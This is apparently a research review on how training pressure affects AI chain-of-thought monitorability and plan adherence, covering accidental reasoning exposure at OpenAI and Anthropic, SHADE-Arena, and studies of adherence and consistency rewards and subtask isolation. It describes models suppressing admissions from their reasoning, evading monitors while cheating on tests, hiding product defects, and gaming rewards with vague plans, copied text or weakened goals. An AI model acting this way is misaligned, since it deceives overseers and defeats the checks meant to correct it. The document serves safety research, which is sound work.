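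OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest any of the three companies came to a controlled experiment on a released model.

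OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts of training did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied this grading to more samples than the training of any affected released model did.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. The tests rule out a large, obvious effect, but a small effect on the grader could still matter in a very long training run. For example, if two blind graders disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

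The review describes a hypothetical case where a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes the model only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff thought this case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

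The review says that such trajectories would make up 1.5 in 10,000 of the total, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so it overstates the pressure tenfold. Correcting the error weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a run of 100 million trajectories would still include 1,500 penalised ones. Outsiders can't calculate the actual number because the total number of trajectories is commercially sensitive.

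Rare statements are also hard to study directly. If a model makes a certain admission in 0.1% of its trajectories, someone who reads 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it. An approver has the same problem with an agent that only occasionally writes that it will skip a step. The agent could stop writing this in its notes without any visible change in a general score.

OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after seeing the first version of the review. The reviewer thinks the post looks reasonable if its unexplained statements are true, but says it would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure people.

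### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score responses, and the reasoning could have influenced their scores. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

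Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. The most relevant measurement comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains.

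The comparison doesn't show that the exposure caused that rise, because Opus 4.6 had also been exposed and Mythos Preview was much more capable. The test may also be a poor measure of the accident's effects. It measures whether a model can keep a secret when told to, but pressure on reasoning probably has more effect on what a model chooses to write when nobody has asked it to hide anything.

In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematical problems with a paraphrase, which didn't hurt its performance. This suggests that the model wasn't using a hidden code in its reasoning on those problems. The test can't show whether the model had left something out, because the paraphrase would leave it out too.

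In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) returned to the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its new estimates of the share of episodes with leaked reasoning that Anthropic trained on:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

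The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because the two figures measure different things. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is far lower than the 8% given in Redwood's review of OpenAI. That review apparently applied the Mythos Preview figure to all three models in the April disclosure. These numbers may change again, because Anthropic says it previously believed almost all the leaks were fixed and then found more. A summary on the investment site Webull reports that Anthropic considers 2.7% a lower bound and wants new controls to bring the share below 0.1%.

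In thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, although it sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. This conclusion is stronger than April's. If it rests mainly on the 3.8%, differences between the models are a problem for it too.

Outsiders criticised Anthropic mostly for letting the mistake recur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* responds to the April disclosure and lists two earlier incidents. In the more recent one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the earlier one, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it.

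Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance of missing it would be $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000, if the samples were independent and the inspector knew what to look for. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of samples. For larger-scale checks, Redwood suggests altering only the chain of thought in a trajectory and seeing whether the reward changes. This is the same kind of experiment as swapping an agent's plan, but it tests the grader.

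Redwood Research limits its criticism, noting that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on readable reasoning and that it doesn't consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. A Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models do put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's, but mainly because training on their output also affects their reasoning.

Independent checking of the August report has been modest. Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The section they reviewed is not the one that contains the exposure estimates.

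### Why the results may differ

The share of training affected is a poor guide to the amount of pressure. In its review of OpenAI's post, Redwood suggests a rough rule that leads to

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times f \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories, $f$ the share in which the grader saw the reasoning, and $r$ the size of the reasoning's effect on reward relative to the total variation in reward. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is then the number of trajectories that would apply the same pressure if reward depended on nothing but the reasoning.

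Two invented examples show how misleading the share of exposed trajectories can be. A run of 20,000 trajectories, all exposed, with $r = 0.3$ has an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 6,000. So does a run of 100 million trajectories with 1.5% exposed and $r = 0.004$. The rule assumes that many weak pushes have the same total effect as a few strong ones. Simple theory predicts this for small learning rates, but Redwood doesn't cite an experiment that confirms it at this scale.

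The grader's criteria probably matter more. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that openly described one gave the grader a reason to mark it down. If reward code receives the reasoning but only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the reasoning doesn't affect the score and $r$ is zero. A preference model might give higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful or polite. The exposures at OpenAI and Anthropic may have included many harmless cases, and a percentage of episodes doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

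Google also looked for changes in the statements that the penalty discouraged. OpenAI's score covers monitorability more generally, so it could stay flat even if one kind of admission disappeared. If OpenAI had trained against a specific admission and then counted how often it appeared, it might have found a result closer to Google's.

The models may also differ. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what their chains of thought contain, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability. A model with more control might adapt to a penalty more quickly, but nobody has shown that this explains what happened in Google's run.

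### Working notes and approved plans

In all three cases, the pressure applied to reasoning the model wrote for itself, so the disclosures are better evidence about the notes an agent keeps while working than about whether an approved plan guides its work.

Suppose a grader can read a coding agent's notes and penalises it for skipping the reproducing test. If the agent responded as Google's model did, it would write less about skipping the test and might skip it just as often. An auditor could still catch this by checking the command record to see whether the agent ran the test.

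Google's result also suggests that complaints in an agent's notes are an unreliable measure of adherence during training. If statements such as "I'll leave out the validation" become less common, the agent may be validating more often or may only have stopped writing the statement, and the only way to tell is to check its actions.

None of this evidence comes from a randomised comparison of many training runs. Even finding an unexposed model for comparison is difficult, because companies train new models partly on text from older ones. Anthropic says that this sequence goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could therefore pick up a habit of leaving things out even if its own graders never saw its chain of thought.

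The evidence also depends on what companies look for and publish. When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping training pressure off its models' reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that its graders had seen some of that reasoning. Redwood had followed the subject closely and still couldn't tell from outside, so the absence of a reported problem is only weak evidence that a company's training didn't have one.

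Companies could learn more about plans from the same accidents if they kept copies of the models from before and after the exposure and ran the plan-swapping test on each copy. If dependence on the plan fell more than it did in a repeat of the training without the exposure, that would be evidence of erosion in production training.

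## Rewarding adherence, and plans too general to constrain anything

If training on results can pull an agent away from its plan, an obvious remedy is to also reward it for following the plan. The bonus has to exceed what the agent gains from taking a shortcut, and the overseer has to tell real adherence from pretence, which is harder. A model that writes its own plan can make it so general, such as "understand the problem, solve it, check the answer", that almost anything it does will comply. It can also decide on a solution first and present it as a plan, or go through the listed steps without doing the work in them. In each case the agent earns the bonus even though the plan has not constrained it.

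### How a vacuous plan gets full marks

A coding agent that reads some code, patches it, glances at the edit and submits has skipped both tests in the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). It scores 0.63 on the measure that Liu and colleagues used. If the plan had been "Understand the problem, make the necessary changes, check the result," the same work would score 1.0. Reading the code would count as the first phase, the patch as the second and the glance as the third, so the agent would have covered every phase in order and done nothing else.

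If the reward includes up to 0.30 points for adherence, this agent earns 0.19 under the standard plan and 0.30 under the vague one. It could also earn 0.30 under the standard plan by writing and running the tests, but that takes more effort and leaves more room for mistakes. Training a planner on this reward therefore encourages vaguer plans.

Stricter scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose a plan makes ten checkable commitments, the agent keeps each one 95% of the time, and a run counts as adherent only if it keeps them all. About 60% of runs then pass, compared with 86% if the plan makes only three commitments. The planner can therefore raise its score by making fewer commitments, even if the executor is no more careful.

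An executor that receives a fixed plan from someone else can't do this, because it doesn't control the wording. The risk arises when training rewards the planner for adherence, or when one model both plans and executes.

### Scoring a run against plans for other tasks

One test for vacuity is to ask whether a run fits its own plan better than it fits plans for other tasks. Let $S(\tau, z)$ be the adherence score of trajectory $\tau$ against plan $z$. For task $i$ out of $n$, the test takes the difference

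$$\Delta_i = S(\tau_i, z_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(\tau_i, z_j).$$

Some invented scores show how it works:

| Planner | Own plan | Other tasks' plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes specific plans | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Writes vacuous plans | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The difference shows that the second planner's plans contain almost nothing specific to the task, even though that planner looks better on adherence alone. The scorer has to read the content of each step, because phase labels such as "patch" would be the same for every bug.

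The other plans should come from the same planner. If they came from a planner that writes specific plans, a run with a vacuous plan might pass easily, scoring 1.00 against its own plan and 0.20 against the others. It is safer to also score each plan against runs from other tasks, because a vacuous plan will fit most of them.

The test works poorly when the tasks are alike. SWE-agent's standard plan is the same for every bug, so the difference is exactly zero, even though the plan rules out patching and submitting without a test. A small difference can therefore mean that the plan is either empty or a sound general procedure. To tell which, an auditor could score the plan against runs that the approver would reject. The patch-and-submit run scores 0.63 under the standard plan and gets full marks under the vague one.

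A high difference is also weak evidence that the plan influenced the work. A plan that names the file mentioned in the bug report will fit that bug far better than it fits other bugs, even though the agent would have edited that file anyway. Testing for influence still requires changing the plan and running the task again. If developers used the difference as a reward, a planner could raise it with harmless details, such as an unusual name for a test file, so the difference seems better suited to audits than to training.

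### Plans written to fit the work

Requiring approval before execution limits how far an agent can fit its plan to its work, because the agent must write the plan before it has run any tests or seen how its patch behaves. The agent may still have worked out the patch while exploring the code. The approver can then object to the patch, but the plan did not guide the search for the fault. The protection disappears if the agent is allowed to revise its plan as it works and the scorer uses the latest version.

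*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in mathematics. Wang and Zhang's models write an analysis of each math problem (its type, useful tools and likely pitfalls), then a plan, then the solution. A separate language model scores how closely the plan follows the analysis, and training gives a bonus of up to 0.1 for this. Wang and Zhang argue that a model could earn the bonus by working out the solution inside the analysis, so that the plan matches it trivially. They therefore score each analysis from 0 to 6 for signs of calculation and deduct 0.1 from the reward for every point above 2, so a score of 3 cancels even the full bonus.

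The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't establish that models do this. They report accuracy, not how often an analysis contained a worked solution. Their ablation is also hard to interpret, because the last two versions should be identical according to the description but have different scores. If the earlier of the two omits the deduction, Qwen3-4B solved about three fewer problems out of 500 without it.

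The same study comes closest to a cross-task test on real models. The researchers replaced the model's analysis and let it write the plan and solution from there. These are its scores on MATH-500, taking a majority vote over 16 attempts:

| Analysis given to the model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 97.2% | 84.8% | 65.8% |
| Its own, sentences shuffled | 96.4% | 82.6% | 57.8% |
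| Generic, with no content | 94.2% | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| Written for another problem | 46.8% | 27.8% | 37.0% |

Wang and Zhang conclude from the last row that the models use the analysis. It clearly affects their answers, and a wrong analysis lowers their scores greatly. But replacing the real analysis with the generic one, the mathematical equivalent of a vacuous plan, lowered scores by only 3 to 6.4 points in these models. Most of the time, the specific content made no difference to whether the model got the answer right. Wang and Zhang also report no matching test of models trained without the adherence reward, so the reward may not be what made the models sensitive to the analysis.

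### Going through the motions

The most direct evidence that models game an adherence reward comes from *Plan Before Search*, in which models write subquestions before they search. The reward for following the plan is based on word overlap. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ subquestions and $t_k$ the reasoning at that step, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2\,|p_k \cap t_k|}{|p_k| + |t_k|},$$

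where the bars count words. Suppose a subquestion has eight words. Reasoning that consists of those eight words and nothing else scores 1. Reasoning that uses all eight but adds 32 words of actual thought scores 16/48, or 0.33. The formula pays the model to repeat the question and stop thinking.

Qwen2.5-3B-Base did roughly that. By about step 90 of training, it was copying its subquestions word for word into its reasoning, and its training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The researchers prevented the collapse by giving full marks to any overlap above 0.25. Copying still earns full marks, but no more than a reasonable attempt does. With the cap in place, the plan reward seems to have helped, since removing it lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 1.7 points for this model and 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned version.

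The cross-task test would not have caught the copying. Reasoning that repeats its own subquestions matches them perfectly and hardly matches another task's, so it would score very well on the difference between the two. The test detects plans that are too general, and this plan may have been good. Catching copying requires checking whether each step produced anything, such as a search that could answer the subquestion.

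Rewards for individual reasoning steps encourage similar behaviour. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models on a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average score of the steps and 60% to an overall verdict. The models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. For example, a solution with three good steps and one bad one averages 0.75. Splitting each good step into three raises the average to 0.90, which adds 0.06 to the weighted reward without correcting the mistake. An agent scored on the share of planned steps it completes could similarly pad its plan with easy steps.

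However, models don't always exploit a crude reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited a model trained with a reward that gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, even if the answer was wrong. On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the model wrote 6.1 lines on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic (63% against 51%). Empty padding would probably not produce that pattern. The audit doesn't rule out subtler tricks, and the threshold was low enough that the model could meet it by reasoning normally.

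None of these studies trained a planner on adherence and then measured whether its plans became vaguer. No one seems to have run that experiment, so the idea that rewarding adherence leads to plans too general to constrain anything has more support from argument and analogy than from experiment.

### A consistency reward that favoured vagueness

The closest analogy comes from exam questions in law and medicine. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on multiple-choice legal questions, rewarding only right answers. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer, from 7% to 31%. Often the reasoning endorsed several options but the answer included only some of them.

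Their remedy was a consistency reward. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checks the reasoning and lists the options the reasoning supports. The model being trained loses points if that list differs from its answer or if the checker finds no clear judgements. The checker only has to recognise sentences such as "option B is invalid", so it doesn't need legal knowledge.

When the researchers used this reward from the start, responses became much shorter. The model increasingly discussed a question as a whole without going through the options, even when the question needed a detailed analysis. Another language model rated these responses worse. General reasoning contains fewer claims that could contradict the answer, just as a general plan contains fewer steps an agent could miss.

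Lin and colleagues avoided this by training in two stages. The first stage, which lasted about 15 steps and used 500 questions, rewarded the model for examining one option at a time, whether or not its answer was right. The second stage dropped that requirement and rewarded consistency and correct answers. Some general responses returned during this stage, but their number levelled off.

| Training on legal questions | Correct answers | Consistent responses | Both correct and consistent |
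|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 58.5% | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| Full method | 56.4% | 94.1% | 54.4% |

The full method also makes easy questions harder, but the two stages alone achieved nearly the same consistency (93.8%). Raw accuracy fell slightly, which a developer tracking only results would have counted as a loss. Legal and medical experts rated 50 responses on a five-point scale and scored the full method only about 0.2 points higher for correctness, so greater consistency improved the reasoning itself only slightly.

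The quality of the checker mattered a great deal. Of the inconsistencies that a much larger model identified, the 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94%, while checkers with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters caught 40% and 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker again produced simpler, more superficial responses.

A similar approach to plans would first train the planner to name files, tests and stopping conditions, and only then reward adherence. In these experiments, the model kept most of its itemised reasoning after the requirement ended, but a planner trained for longer with an adherence bonus could go back to writing vague plans. Since a person has to approve the plan anyway, rejecting vague plans throughout training is probably more reliable.

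### Weakening the goal

A planner can also make its task easier by leaving out parts of the request. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate requests into a formal planning language. A standard program, the solver, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The solver checks only the translation, so if the request is to stack three blocks and the model writes a goal that mentions two, the solver can solve the wrong problem.

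Training on solver success alone encouraged this. The solver found a plan for 39.8% of the translations, but only 25.6% were both solvable and faithful to the request. So 35.7% of the solvable translations had changed the task, most often by weakening the goal. When Qwen2.5-7B was prompted without this training, 34.8% of its translations were solvable and 27.1% were also faithful, so training apparently produced more solvable translations but slightly fewer that were also faithful.

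The researchers' own method gives one model three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor uses the solver's error messages to repair failures. The Actor earns a point if its first attempt works, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor earns a point for final success, minus 0.1 for each repair. With this method, 70.8% of translations were solvable and 66.3% were both solvable and faithful, so only 6.4% of the solvable translations had changed the task.

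Scoring the first attempt separately is useful because later repairs can make up for an unfaithful translation. Suppose a faithful translation and an unfaithful one both fail at first, and the Editor can make either solvable in two repairs. Both end with a reward of 0.8, so the final result gives the model no reason to start with the faithful one. Zhang, Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Similarly, if an executor can rescue any plan, its success isn't evidence that the plan was good.

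Why the Judge helps so much is less clear. Without it, 33.3% of successes had changed the task. But the Judge learns only from the solver, and by the paper's proof, an ideal Judge would reproduce the solver's verdict and give weakened goals full marks. The real Judge averaged 0.76 on faithful successes and 0.48 on unfaithful ones. It seems to help because its errors in predicting the solver happen to lower the scores of unfaithful translations, and this may not carry over to other tasks.

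The paper also claims that sharing parameters between the roles reduces the possible gain from reward hacking. According to its theorem, this gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$ when the Actor is a separate model with $P$ parameters, and at most about $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ when only $h$ parameters belong to the Actor alone. Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the hacking gradient in each direction. Since $h$ is about 1.67% of the model, sharing would reduce the possible gain roughly 7.7-fold.

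This result depends on the strong assumption that the hacking gradient is random noise spread evenly over all directions, and it counts only changes that leave the Judge and Editor unaffected. But a weakened goal is likely to affect both, because it makes success easier to predict and failures easier to repair. All three roles could then benefit from the same hack, and sharing parameters would offer no protection. In the planner and executor trained by Wan and colleagues, shared parameters may even have helped the planner take over the work.

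The supporting experiment is also weak. On a version of the block-stacking task with disguised names, the shared model succeeded 71% of the time and three separate models succeeded 0% of the time. A system hacking its reward should often produce output that the solver accepts but that is unfaithful. Complete failure suggests that training the separate models went wrong. The results for removing roles are also inconsistent, since the system without a Judge scores 0% on this task in one place and 13% faithful success in another.

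### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and behaviour

Two studies from October 2026 reward a model when its written reasoning agrees with what it does. Both concern chains of thought, not approved plans.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) added text to each prompt that might change the model's behaviour, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. They used a language model as two separate judges. One was given only the final answer and decided whether it showed the target behaviour. The other was given only the reasoning and decided whether it cited the added text as a reason for that behaviour.

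| Answer shows the target behaviour | Reasoning attributes it to the added text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

The reward penalises a model for acting on the added text without saying so, and for saying it will act on the text and then doing something else. The second penalty matters for plans because, without it, an agent could announce a step and then skip it without being penalised.

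Fu and colleagues estimated how often a monitor catches behaviour that the added text caused, which can't be observed directly. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 80% of runs with the added text and 40% without it, and a monitor flags 60% of the cases that occur with the text. At least half of those cases are due to the text, but the monitor might have flagged mostly the other half. Its detection rate for cases the text caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The researchers therefore report one score based on the upper limit and another based on the lower, each adjusted for false alarms.

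They tested this reward and two methods that train a model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself, using three models and three monitors. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. With the reward in the table, the upper score rose by between 0.75 and 30.5 points out of 100, with the largest gains for Mistral Small 3.2. Results on some individual tasks got considerably worse. The researchers didn't test models trying to evade the monitor, and they don't claim that the reasoning became more faithful.

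If this table is adapted to plans, the target behaviour should be performing the planned step, so that an agent earns the most by running the reproducing test and saying so. In the deception tasks, a model earns 4 points for deceiving openly and nothing for ignoring the incentive. If the target were "skips the reproducing test", the agent would earn the most by skipping the test and admitting it.

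The other study doesn't need judges. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several attempts at the same prompt and reward reasoning that predicts its own output better than the reasoning from the other attempts does. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to the output of attempt $i$ after reading the reasoning from attempt $k$. With $n$ attempts and an output of $L_i$ tokens, the reward for attempt $i$ is

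$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}.$$

Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is 0.275, and the logarithm is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the reasoning is so general that the output is equally likely after all four, the logarithm is zero.

This has the same form as the cross-task test, but it compares attempts at one task, so similar tasks are no longer a problem. However, if there is only one sensible way to do the task, even detailed reasoning will look the same in every attempt and earn no reward.

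Anwar and colleagues mainly used the reward to repair models with damaged reasoning. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor, until it cheated in 86.3% of attempts and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Training with the new reward then reduced cheating to 26.6% of attempts and raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught to 37.4%. The share of truly correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The second experiment used a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects. Training with the reward reduced its denials of defects from 55.6% of cases to 24.5%, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

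The researchers checked for the kinds of gaming that spoiled the word-overlap reward. Rewarding length alone produced coding reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor still caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Removing copies of the final answer from the reasoning hardly changed the monitorability scores. The researchers also penalised changes in what the model outputs after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. Without that penalty, the coding monitor caught more cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts, compared with 3.9% when the penalty was used.

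Training with this reward changes the reasoning so that it predicts the output better. Training a planner this way would, in effect, fit the plan to the work. An approved plan would have to stay fixed while training changed the executor, and neither study tested that. Anwar and colleagues also note that extending the method to agents that act over many steps would take increasing amounts of compute, because it requires sampling and scoring alternative continuations.

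## Limiting what each subtask executor can see

An agent that can see the whole task can solve it its own way and ignore the approved plan. Rewarding adherence may only teach it to look compliant. Information isolation removes much of the opportunity to deviate by showing each executor only its own subtask. Separate model calls answer the approved subquestions without seeing the main question, and a final call combines their answers.

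### One question from start to finish

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this method, which they call factored decomposition. One of their examples asks, "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" Under their procedure, the model handles the question in five calls. Apart from instructions and worked examples, each call receives only what the table lists:

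| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The question and the choices (yes or no) | Two subquestions |
| First subquestion | "When was the band The Shins formed?" | 1996 |
| Second subquestion | "When was the band Paramore formed?" | 2004 |
| Decomposition again | The question, the choices, and both subanswers | A signal that it has enough information |
| Final answer | The question, the choices, and both subquestions with their answers | Yes |

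A model that sees everything at once can choose "yes" first and then supply two dates that agree with it. The call that dates Paramore can't do this, because its input doesn't mention a comparison between two bands. If the user had added "I think the answer is no", the input would have left that out too. This is how the limit from information theory is useful in practice: an executor that sees only the plan can reflect only what the plan conveys about the task.

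The model wrote these subquestions and nobody approved them, but a person could easily review them before the second call. Review is harder when one subquestion depends on the answer to another, because it then contains a placeholder for that answer.

Isolation doesn't guarantee that the subquestions determine the answer. The decomposition call receives the main question and could pass it on as a subquestion, so that one executor does the whole task. An executor could also return more than it was asked for, such as "2004, some years after The Shins", which does the comparison for the final call. The final call also receives the main question, and may use formation dates the model learned in training instead of the subanswers. Changing 2004 to 1990 would test whether the final call relies on the subanswers, since it should switch to "no" if it does.

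### What isolation gained and cost

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one chat model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions need several steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two forms of decomposition. The model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context in one form, and answered them in separate calls in the other.

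Two of the faithfulness tests came from Lanham and colleagues. One cut the model's reasoning short, and its score was higher when the model needed more of the reasoning to reach its answer. The other inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
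| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance when reasoning is cut short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Full isolation was the most faithful of the three methods and the least accurate. Writing subquestions without isolation (the middle column) produced about 80% of the improvement on inserted mistakes. Isolation made much more difference to the other two measures. Decomposition without isolation left the model more open to a wrong suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did. The model still lost 9.2 points under full isolation, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer could see the suggestion.

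None of the three methods had a clear advantage against a different bias. When the correct choice in every worked example was "A", accuracy changed by less than 3 points under each method.

The inserted mistakes also suggest that the final call often did not follow the altered reasoning. The researchers reviewed that reasoning and judged that over two-thirds of it contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They correctly infer that the table understates the model's sensitivity to errors that mattered. But if two-thirds of the answers should have changed and 33.6% did, even the isolated version responded to only about half of those errors. The model may have answered from its own knowledge or corrected the mistake in a later step.

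Isolation probably lowered accuracy because it withheld useful information along with the biases. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the main question, and then asked them again without fixing them. On OpenBookQA, the isolated version scored 85.7%, below the model's 88.0% with worked examples and no reasoning, perhaps because elementary science questions don't have many parts to separate.

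Losing information can also make a model look less sycophantic. In a further test, users described their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language research. The isolated version disagreed with the user in 14.7% of answers, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree in about half. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as an improvement in faithfulness, because they think the model was still sycophantic but failed to write subquestions that conveyed the user's views.

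Nobody seems to have repeated these faithfulness tests on a current model. Newer models are probably better at writing self-contained subquestions, but they also know more, so the final call can more easily answer without using the subanswers. Recent studies mostly measure task success in systems that separate contexts for other reasons.

### Factored cognition

The method grew out of an older idea called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought argued for supervising the steps of an AI system's work instead of its results, and steps are much easier to supervise if each one makes sense by itself.

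Ought's early experiments used people instead of models. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described workspaces with a time budget and a limit on how many characters could go in and out. Participants could pass on part of their time budget with a subquestion. These limits were meant to make participants divide their work into small units. A character limit also leaves less room for hints, although an answer as short as "yes" can still contain one.

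### Subagents with separate contexts

Many current agent systems also give subtasks to separate model calls, but mainly to get more work done. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and creates subagents to search in parallel, each with its own context. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test.

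That is weak evidence for isolation itself, because the multi-agent system also did far more computing. Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes one benefit of isolation, "context protection". A customer-support agent can get a summary of 50 to 100 tokens from a subagent instead of reading more than 2,000 tokens of order history. But Anthropic also warns that every handoff loses information, and advises against giving the planning, implementation and testing of one feature to different agents. SWE-agent's plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) divides the work in much this way, so isolating each step would probably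 make the agent worse at fixing bugs.

Validation may be an exception, since a separate agent can run tests without knowing why the code was written as it was. But Anthropic says the most significant failure of such agents is running one or two tests and declaring success, so the approver would still need a record of which tests the agent ran.

Stronger models may reduce the benefit of subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that subagents raised scores only slightly on randomly chosen tasks, at several times the cost. On a hard task that involved rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

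Separate contexts also don't necessarily hide the main question. In *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), each worker sees the question but not the other workers' reasoning, because the workers would otherwise copy one another. That makes their evidence more independent, but each worker can still try to answer the whole question. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), isolated agents still receive the status of every task, the latest tool input of each running task, and whatever the lead agent writes in their instructions.

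The lead agent also doesn't have to accept what its subagents report. *Mosaic* (2026) instructs each subagent to complete only its assigned task, but the lead agent can investigate discrepancies with its own tools and always writes the final answer. This makes sense for accuracy, since a subagent may be wrong, but it means the subagents could complete every subtask in an approved plan without affecting the result.

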